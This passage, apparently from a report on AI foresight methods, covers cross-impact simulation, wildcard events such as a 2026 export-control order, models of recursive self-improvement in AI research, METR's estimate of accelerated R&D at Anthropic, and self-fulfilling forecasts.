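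A wildcard can also affect countries other than the one where it happens. Leena Ilmola, writing for the Finnish research institute ETLA, points out that any particular extreme event is unlikely, but the effects of some such event reach Finland quite often through its links with the rest of the world. A mid-sized country with no leading AI company is in much the same position.

### Simulating how events affect each other

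Gordon and Olaf Helmer had begun working on connected events in 1966. They turned the idea into a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and found instructions, for example to raise the chance of event 12 by 10% and lower that of event 53 by 15%. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, but sometimes the best move was to invest in a different event that would make it more likely.

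Gordon and Hayward programmed the procedure on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968, with scores from −10 to +10 for the strength of each influence. Unlike the cross-impact balances described earlier, which only sort combinations into consistent and inconsistent ones, the simulation produces probabilities. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, describes a later version that uses odds. It works like this:

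1. Experts list the events and estimate the probability of each by a chosen year.
2. For every pair, they estimate what the probability of one event would become if the other happened.
3. The computer picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its probability.
4. The computer adjusts the odds of the other events.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until it has decided every event, which completes one run.
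6. It carries out many runs. The share of runs in which an event happens is that event's new probability.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25, and a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. If a disaster would raise the chance of strict government limits from 20% to 60%, it multiplies the odds by six. Multiplying odds rather than probabilities keeps every adjusted probability below 100%.

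Suppose the inspectorate's team gives a large AI disaster a 10% chance by 2030 if governments impose no strict limits, and gives strict limits a 20% chance if there is no disaster. A disaster would raise the chance of strict limits to 60%, and strict limits would lower the chance of a disaster to 5%. In half of the runs, the computer simulates the disaster first, and strict limits occur in 24% of those runs (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%). In the other half, it simulates the limits first, so their chance stays at 20%. Overall, the chance of strict limits rises to 22% and the chance of a disaster falls to 9.5%.

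The random order is a weakness here because, in half the runs, governments settle their policy before they could know about a disaster and can't change it later. Real governments can change the law afterwards, so 24% is the more sensible answer. Gordon and others later experimented with versions that follow events through time, and the inspectorate's team would need a version like that.

### Where the numbers come from

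Most of the numbers in the simulation come from experts' judgement. For *n* events, the experts have to estimate *n*² − *n* influences. Most studies include 10 to 40 events, according to Gordon, which means 90 to 1,560 estimates.

Some inconsistent estimates are easy to catch. If one event has a 50% chance and another a 60% chance, they must happen together in at least 10 and at most 50 futures out of 100. The chance of the first, given the second, must therefore be between 17% and 83%. An expert who answers 5% has to revise at least one of the estimates, and Gordon thinks finding such conflicts is one of the main benefits of the exercise.

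The check misses other conflicts, including one in Gordon's own example. Event 1 has a 25% chance, which rises to 60% if event 2 happens. Event 2 has a 40% chance, which rises to 50% if event 1 happens. Both answers are within the limits. But the chance of both events happening is 24% if calculated as 60% of 40%, and 12.5% if calculated as 50% of 25%. The two results should match if the answers are ordinary conditional probabilities. The answers might still make sense as judgements about what each event would *cause*, since a disaster can lead to new laws without new laws leading to a disaster. A team should tell its experts before they begin whether it wants conditional probabilities or judgements about causes.

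Errors can also multiply. Suppose a disaster and a leaked company memo would each multiply the odds of strict limits by six. If both happen, the simulation multiplies the odds by 36, which raises the chance from 20% to 90%. But if both work by alarming the public, the memo may add little alarm after the disaster, so 90% may be too high.

Even a careful expert has little evidence for estimating the chance of an event with no precedent. Four years without an AI disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 53%. The AI systems in those years were also weaker than the ones people want to know about.

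In the inspectorate's example, raising the chance of a disaster from 2% to 30% raises the chance of strict limits only from about 20% to 26%. But the chance of both a disaster and strict limits, the combination someone would write up as a scenario, rises about fifteenfold, from 0.7% to 10.7%. More runs do not reduce this sensitivity, because they reduce only the noise from the random draws.

The same problem affects larger models. Undheim and Ahmad's *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* projected 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075 and added catastrophes, with runaway AI as one of its five scenarios. The modelled world recovered within 25 years from even a very deep catastrophe if it happened alone. When catastrophes were assumed to modestly amplify each other, three to five at about the same time put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone. The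 difference between these results comes from the assumed amplification, and no one has observed several global catastrophes of this kind at once. The model is useful for showing how much depends on that assumption, but it offers little evidence about whether the assumption is true.

### Three real surprises

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that cost a fraction as much to train as its Western competitors' systems. The Government Office for Science says the release ended America's uncontested leadership in AI.

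On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

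On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

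The published scenario sets contained something like each of these.

| Surprise | Closest match | What the match lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's release | CFG's drivers include a US lead over China of less than a year and powerful open models | The centre added an ending with more widely spread AI development only in its final review, after the release |
| The order of June 2026 | In "Take-Off", from the Government Office for Science, a US partnership controls the best systems and close allies wait months for limited access | This happens once AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, from 2029, and does not involve an order against one company |
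| The mathematical proofs | In the office's two middle scenarios, AI is far ahead of experts in mathematics by 2030 | The proofs came about four years before that date |

These matches deserve only modest credit. A set with five long scenarios contains hundreds of statements, and someone looking back can usually find one that fits. The British set came out on 15 June 2026, three days after the order, so it could not have helped anyone prepare. In the OECD's set, Hobbs and colleagues varied only the pace of AI progress, which left no place for a government order.

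Still, the sets came closer to the effect than to the cause for both DeepSeek and the June order. A department that had asked what it would do if the US government withheld the best models would have been better prepared in June, even if its scenario had involved a merger of American companies several years later.

Some weak signals preceded the export control order. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government voluntary oversight of new models, as Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* recounts. But the administration had previously taken a hands-off approach to the industry, and an observer could reasonably have read the March dispute as a disagreement over military use. The usual sources would not have helped much either. A Commerce official told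 Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the export control order, according to S&P Global (2026), and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it.

The proofs are harder to classify. Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, distinguishes sudden events from gradual changes that people fail to notice, and finds that published examples of wildcards do not always fit the definition. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years, so only the speed of the progress was surprising. The proofs also count against the British office's two slow scenarios, in which AI is still limited at producing novel insights in 2030. A team still using those scenarios would have to explain why mathematics is an exception.

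The June order also shows a gap in the inspectorate's definitions. Limits count as strict only if they are in force on 31 December 2030, so an order that lasts 18 days in June would not count, even if it stopped a company's foreign researchers from using its best model. The team could fix this by counting any binding restriction that lasts, say, three months or more, and treating shorter ones as wildcards.

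### Events missing from the list

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued that people misuse statistics in ways that hide extreme events, fail to prepare for them, and afterwards explain them as if they had been predictable. Taleb thinks such events account for almost everything important in history, a claim that Undheim and Ahmad attribute partly to "characteristic hyperbole". Even a weaker version of the claim is a serious objection to wildcard lists, because if nobody lists the decisive events, careful analysis of the others could make a government more confident but no safer.

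Undheim and Ahmad also describe work on "dragon-kings", extreme events that may have recognisable properties and might in theory be predictable. Some AI shocks could be dragon-kings, but a team can't count on it.

The better reply to Taleb is that a team can test a plan against effects without naming their causes. Many different events would have the same few effects on the inspectorate. It might lose access to the AI model its inspectors use, or find that companies have automated their research two years early or stopped answering its questions. A foreign inspectorate that relied on Fable would have lost its main tool on 12 June 2026, and its staff would have faced the same problem whether the cause was an export order, a bankruptcy or a cyberattack.

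This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the team can overlook an effect as easily as a cause. The cause also matters once the event has happened. In mid-June nobody outside the talks could tell whether the models would be gone for two weeks or two years, and the two call for different responses.

Ilmola says that guarding against every extreme event is infeasible, but that some protection costs almost nothing and comes as a by-product of other work. The inspectorate could keep a second model running on its own computers and have its staff practise with it. If that costs £200,000 a year and would save £4 million each time the main model became unavailable, it is worth the money when the annual chance of losing the main model is above 5%. That chance covers all causes combined, including those nobody has named, so the team does not have to list them.

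## Modelling feedback loops in AI development

A blockade or a licensing order interrupts AI development from outside, but abrupt change could also come from AI development itself, if each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next. A fairly simple equation can model this kind of change, with output that grows slowly for years and then shoots upwards. Predicting when the change would happen is much harder, because the date depends on the difference between two quantities that nobody has measured well.

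### The loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three reinforcing loops. In the first, AI writes better software for training and running AI. In the second, it designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build more of them. The software loop is probably the fastest, because a better training method can be used in the next model without building a new factory.

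Reinvesting revenue creates another feedback loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of an office worker. If the chip earned $20 an hour, or even $200, its owner could buy many more chips, which would earn more money and train better AI.

Balancing loops counteract the reinforcing loops that speed up AI development. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Accidents can lead to rules that slow development. Some companies have also adopted policies that can slow their own work. Anthropic has defined a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises this as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before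 AI contributed much. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and its own AI development easier to monitor, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

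### The simplest model

The smallest useful model contains only the software loop and the growing difficulty of research. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. More effort raises the growth rate of *S*, but doubling the effort usually less than doubles that rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. Better software lowers the growth rate, because the easy improvements have already been made. The growth rate is proportional to *E*ᵃ / *S*ᵇ, where *a* measures the gain from extra research and *b* the rise in difficulty.

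Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort then rises in step with the quality of the software, so *S* can replace *E*. The growth rate becomes proportional to *S*ᵏ, where *k* = *a* − *b*. Multiplying the growth rate by *S* gives the speed of change, and a suitable choice of time unit removes the constant:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*¹⁺ᵏ

Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵏ, so the next doubling takes 2⁻ᵏ times as long. If the first doubling takes a year and *k* is 0.2, the second takes 0.87 years and the third 0.76.

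| *k* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.1 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 1.9 years | 13.9 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At *k* = 0, growth is exponential. Below zero, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above zero, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is 7.7 years at *k* = 0.2. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote.

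No real system can reach infinity, but the sign of *k* still makes a large difference to the forecast, and *k* is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If researchers think *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.8, then *k* could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, and ten doublings could take 30 years or just over three. Early data would not help much. After the first year, telling *k* = 0.2 from *k* = −0.2 would require distinguishing a second doubling of 10.4 months from one of 13.8 months, using benchmark scores that vary a good deal for other reasons.

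The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) challenges this by considering the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Growth towards a vertical asymptote is possible only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every new model takes at least three months to train and put to work, there can be only four generations in a year, and four finite gains cannot add up to an infinite one. Each gain could still be larger than the last, which would make growth faster than exponential but never vertical. The paper describes this possibility as neglected. It is only slightly reassuring for planners, because a thousandfold improvement in four generations would be about as disruptive as an asymptote.

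### Letting the loop grow stronger

A fixed *k* is wrong for the present because people still do part of the research. While they do nearly all of it, better AI adds little research effort, and progress depends on hiring and on buying computers. As AI takes over more of the work, *k* rises and may pass zero. Nothing dramatic has to happen at that threshold, but beyond it each doubling takes less time than the one before, where previously each took more.

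Tom Davidson's takeoff model follows this transition. It measures software and chips together in "2020-FLOP", the number of operations a calculation would have taken with the software of 2020. If better software halves the operations a task needs, the supply of 2020-FLOP doubles with no new chips. The larger supply allows more software research, which improves the software again. As *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises the model, AI contributes to its own development somewhat before it contributes as much to the wider economy, and the loop can either fade out or keep accelerating. Davidson defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. The median is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The long end is about 16 times the short end, so the added detail has not removed the main weakness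 of the simple equation.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, splits the automation of AI research into stages. First, AI automates coding. Then it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. With both abilities, it can replace human researchers, and human work no longer limits the speed of the feedback loop.

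The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August 2026 estimates the date of the first stage in three ways: by extrapolating time horizons, revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the update derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027, and with eight months it would be mid-2029.

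The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement provides less support than it appears to, because all three methods feed into the same model and extend recent growth. The authors' own forecasts differed widely, with overall medians for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range extended to 2070.

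The August version also began to simulate the training required before a software improvement can have any effect. This lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff, for much the same reason given in the generation-time argument.

### How strong is the loop?

The growth in AI companies' code output is one clue to how much AI speeds up their research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa uses this increase to estimate the effect on research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every result needs fixed amounts of code and of other work, then even if coding took no time, they could only double their results and their code. An eightfold rise in code means that the bottleneck is less strict than this, unless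 much of the new code contributes nothing. Kwa concludes that researchers' output has plausibly more than doubled, while others at METR disagree. The argument's weak point is the value of the extra code, since people write more code when it takes less effort.

The loop can sustain itself only if AI speeds up real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do there. Influential forecasts imply that by 2027 AI should complete tasks that take people years. In Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks, because real work is messier than a benchmark that a computer can mark. The gap is also widening. At 80% success, the time horizon for OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's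 chart.

If Naam is right, *a* is lower than benchmark trends suggest, because people still have to divide up the work, check it and handle the messy parts. This is good evidence against reading a benchmark time horizon as a description of real work. It is weaker evidence against the feedback loop, since an assistant that handles only short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures.

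Faster AI progress does not prove that the feedback loop is strong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability, including straight lines and hyperbolas (which rise towards infinity at a finite date), and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, caused it. A new method can raise the pace of progress once, without the continuing acceleration that a feedback loop would produce.

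### A loop that never settles

Balancing loops cause a different difficulty. The cross-impact matrix for the inspectorate had three drivers, and nothing in it affected government limits. Suppose governments do react to automated research, so that its presence pushes towards strict limits with a score of 2 and its absence pushes towards light limits with a score of 2. The other scores stay the same.

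None of the eight combinations of computing growth, research automation and limits is consistent. If research is automated, limits must be strict, which stalls computing growth and so prevents automation. If research is not automated, limits must be light, so computing grows and research becomes automated. An analyst who starts from growth, automation and light limits and updates all three drivers together goes through six states and then returns to the first.

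| Computing growth | AI research | Limits | What changes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues | Automated | Light | Governments tighten the limits |
| Continues | Automated | Strict | Computing growth stalls |
| Stalls | Automated | Strict | Companies go back to human researchers |
| Stalls | Not automated | Strict | Governments relax the limits |
| Stalls | Not automated | Light | Computing growth resumes |
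| Continues | Not automated | Light | Companies automate research again |

The other two combinations alternate with each other only because all the drivers update at once. If one driver changes at a time, both combinations lead into the cycle of six. The cycle itself doesn't depend on the order of updating, because only one driver is due to change in each of its states.

A method that looks for settled end states therefore finds none, even though the matrix describes a believable sequence of events. A team that got this empty result might conclude that it had scored something wrongly and adjust the numbers until the method found a stable combination. Those changes would remove the most important information in the matrix, which is that governments and companies may keep reacting to each other.

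It is doubtful that research automation would end when computing stalls, because a company that has learned to automate research won't forget how when chips run short. If the team makes automation permanent, the sequence stops at the third row, with automated research, stalled computing and strict limits, a combination that the original matrix ruled out. A strong enough opposing influence also removes the cycle. If rivalry between the US and China adds 3 to the score for light limits, whatever happens to research, governments never tighten them, and growth, automation and light limits continue together.

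The matrix also omits how long each influence takes to have an effect, which the inspectorate needs to know. If a company automates its research in mid-2028 and governments take 18 months to respond, strict limits will be in force on 31 December 2030. If governments take three years, the limits will still be light on that date and the inspectors will have much more to do. Experts who score the strength of each influence should therefore also estimate its delay.

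### METR's measurement of November 2026

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the staff on the project came to believe this, though disagreements remained.

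The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate changes a good deal with the method.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
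| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic earlier estimated 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

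METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but as Rodriguez explains, METR did not think they could account for how long it had lasted. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

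METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The acceleration may look too large because the index concentrates on tasks that a computer can check, and because Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had recently risen again. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

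Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. An estimate by outsiders with eleven weeks of access is still much better than a staff poll, but the 80% figure in particular depends on METR's judgement.

The measurement also matters for the company's own brake. A balancing loop of this kind works only if someone notices the trigger in time, and here it is disputed whether the trigger has already occurred. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who did not work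 on either report, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

### Filtering the model on the new figure

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated it into the terms of the AI Futures Model and estimated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. This is roughly the result if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then give 1.8 times the old pace if the causes add, or 2 to the power of 0.8, about 1.74 times, if they multiply.

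Making AI progress as a whole 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Suppose better software supplies half of all progress and extra computing power the other half. Software then has to improve 2.4 times as fast. If software progress also rises only with the square root of research labour, because experiments need computers as well as people, effective labour has to increase 5.8-fold. Both assumptions are illustrative, but under any similar ones the feedback loop was already much stronger than the forecasters had expected. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

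The team then kept the August model and filtered its results:

1. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input and runs the model, many times over.
2. For each run, it records how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026.
3. It keeps the runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate and discards the others.
4. The SAR dates in the remaining runs form the new forecast.

Of 10,000 runs drawn from Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 400 would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 in time. The median SAR date in the runs that matched was February 2027. In the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The team also tried keeping only the runs with a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because runs that matched only the November figure had usually been speeding up even more abruptly.

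They compared the result with simpler methods, most of which ignore any further acceleration from automation.

| Method | SAR date |
| --- | --- |
| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the software speed-up gained per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
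| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much more they get done | Mid-2028 |

Davidson's simpler "toy" model also pointed to 2027, if the software loop can keep accelerating by itself. All the authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

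The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on Anthropic's data about itself, and an error in those data would move them all in the same direction. The filter also treats METR's figure of 1.7 as precise. If the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one, which METR would not find surprising, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, and far more of the August runs would have passed the filter, with later dates.

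### When the model itself is wrong

Filtering can only select from the futures a model already contains. When an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, a team has to consider that the model's structure was wrong, and not just that an unlikely outcome occurred.

Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the structure of the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and left 10% for all other structures, which together gave it a 40% chance. The chance that the model's structure was right and the observation occurred was 0.9 × 4%, or 3.6%. The chance that the structure was wrong and the observation occurred was 0.1 × 40%, or 4%. The observation therefore raises the chance that the structure is wrong from 10% to about 53%, and a forecast from the filtered runs covers only the remaining 47%, in which the structure is right.

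Lifland and colleagues looked for the error by considering both different inputs and changes to the model itself, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI systems that are close to the Automated Coder milestone. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone surprised by METR's report had been slow to update, because Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier. Still, many people were surprised. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

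Recent AI progress can also be explained with the loop playing little part. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed constant. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic had no such break in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from training its models to reason, a year later. Another forum writer, dprkay, found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that METR's data also fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

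METR, which saw evidence these writers had not seen, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But nostalgebraist's comparison explains, more easily than a general account of AI speeding up research, why the pace changed at one company and not across the industry. If a training method caused the change, Anthropic's progress should stay at about twice the old pace, whereas the pace should keep rising if a feedback loop caused it.

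It would take months to tell whether the company's pace was holding at double the old one or still accelerating. At a steady double pace, the company makes half a year's worth of progress at the old pace in three months and two years' worth in twelve. If the pace keeps doubling every six months, it makes 0.6 years' worth in three months and 4.3 in twelve. With an uncertainty as wide as METR's, nobody could tell 0.5 from 0.6 by February 2027, the filtered model's median date for SAR. By November, the difference would be obvious.

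How well a model can handle abrupt change depends on the kind of change. For a threshold inside the loop, a team can run the model over a range of values for *k*, and should publish the resulting range of dates instead of a single date. It can add an outside shock, such as a chip blockade, by assuming a probability for it. But no choice of inputs will reproduce a change in the loop's structure, such as researchers finding a way of improving AI that the equations leave out, or governments beginning to react in a model that omitted them. The best a team can do is run several models with different structures, reserve some probability for all of them being wrong, and treat a failed forecast as a reason to raise that probability.

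The inspectorate's team had estimated a 34% chance that research would be automated by the end of 2030. Suppose it now gives equal weight to two readings: a strengthening loop, which would raise that chance to 90%, and a single speed-up, which would leave it at 34%. Its new estimate is 62%. The timing of the team's plan changes even more than the probability. The team had planned to hire a small core of inspectors in 2027 and decide on the rest after checking its signpost at the end of 2028. If the loop is strengthening, companies could have automated their research a year before that check, so the team should move the signpost to late 2027 and watch whether the pace of progress is still rising.

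## When a published scenario changes what it describes

Like research, chips and laws, a forecast can become part of a feedback loop, because the companies, investors and governments it describes can read it and change their plans. This effect is easy to calculate when the forecast is a single number and readers' responses are known. It is much harder to measure for published AI scenarios, although people have credited or blamed several of them for substantial effects.

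### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The usual name for this effect, the self-fulfilling prophecy, comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented case of a solvent bank that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour rush to take out their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

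Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than everyday usage. The prophecy has to be false at first and become true because people act on it. If two countries would have gone to war anyway, a forecast of war was already correct. The two cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, because the prophet can point to the war as proof in both. Critics of AI scenarios fear something very similar to Merton's example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable, answer each other's "defensive" moves with their own, and build up arms until the war comes.

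In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it. For example, a dam might stay up because engineers warned that it would burst and the owner then repaired it.

### A forecast that stays true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). A forecaster could allow for the reaction and publish a corrected figure, but people would then react to that figure too.

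Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered the objection in 1954, and so did Herbert Simon, who used election polls as an example. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the argument. Let *P* be the published forecast and *R*(*P*) the outcome after people have reacted to it. A correct public forecast is a value *P*\* for which

*R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*.

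At least one such value exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. For a probability, a forecast of 0% cannot be higher than the resulting chance, and a forecast of 100% cannot be lower. Since the resulting chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal somewhere.

Suppose an AI incident has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability *p* makes companies careful enough to lower the chance to 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecast that is still correct after publication must satisfy *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives 40%. Publishing that forecast lowers the chance from 60% to 40%.

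A forecaster who doesn't know the formula might still find this number by trial and error, each time publishing the chance that resulted from the previous forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. In the last column of the table, the reaction is 0.9 − 1.2*p*, or zero if that is negative.

| Round | Mild reaction: forecast and resulting chance | Strong reaction: forecast and resulting chance |
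| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60%, then 30% | 90%, then 0% |
| 2 | 30%, then 45% | 0%, then 90% |
| 3 | 45%, then 37.5% | 90%, then 0% |
| 4 | 37.5%, then 41.25% | 0%, then 90% |

With the mild reaction, the forecast's distance from 40% halves with each revision. The strong reaction also has a self-consistent forecast, at about 41%, but the revisions never reach it. Even starting from 42%, the forecasts would move away from 41%, and after about 20 revisions they would be swinging between 0% and 90%.

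Smaller revisions solve this problem. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards the latest result each time, the forecasts go from 90% to 45%, then 40.5%, then 40.95%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on such predictions, describes a similar technique of slowing the retraining of computer models to prevent large jumps.

### The same result in machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem for models that learn from data. In its example, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges that borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank retrains its model as the data change, and the new model changes the data again.

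Let θ stand for the model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) for the loss, or penalty for error, on a data point *Z*. Each retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ).

The result depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. The other two describe the loss: β limits how quickly its slope can change, and γ is its minimum curvature. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

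ε < γ/β.

If ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to settle. For a forecast of one probability, scored by squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold is 1. Trial and error is therefore certain to work if a change of one percentage point in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than one point. In the two examples, the outcome moved by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

Sudden jumps in how outcomes respond to a forecast are a bigger problem. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an event that always happens if the forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A regulator could create this situation by banning a product as soon as its official risk reached 50%.

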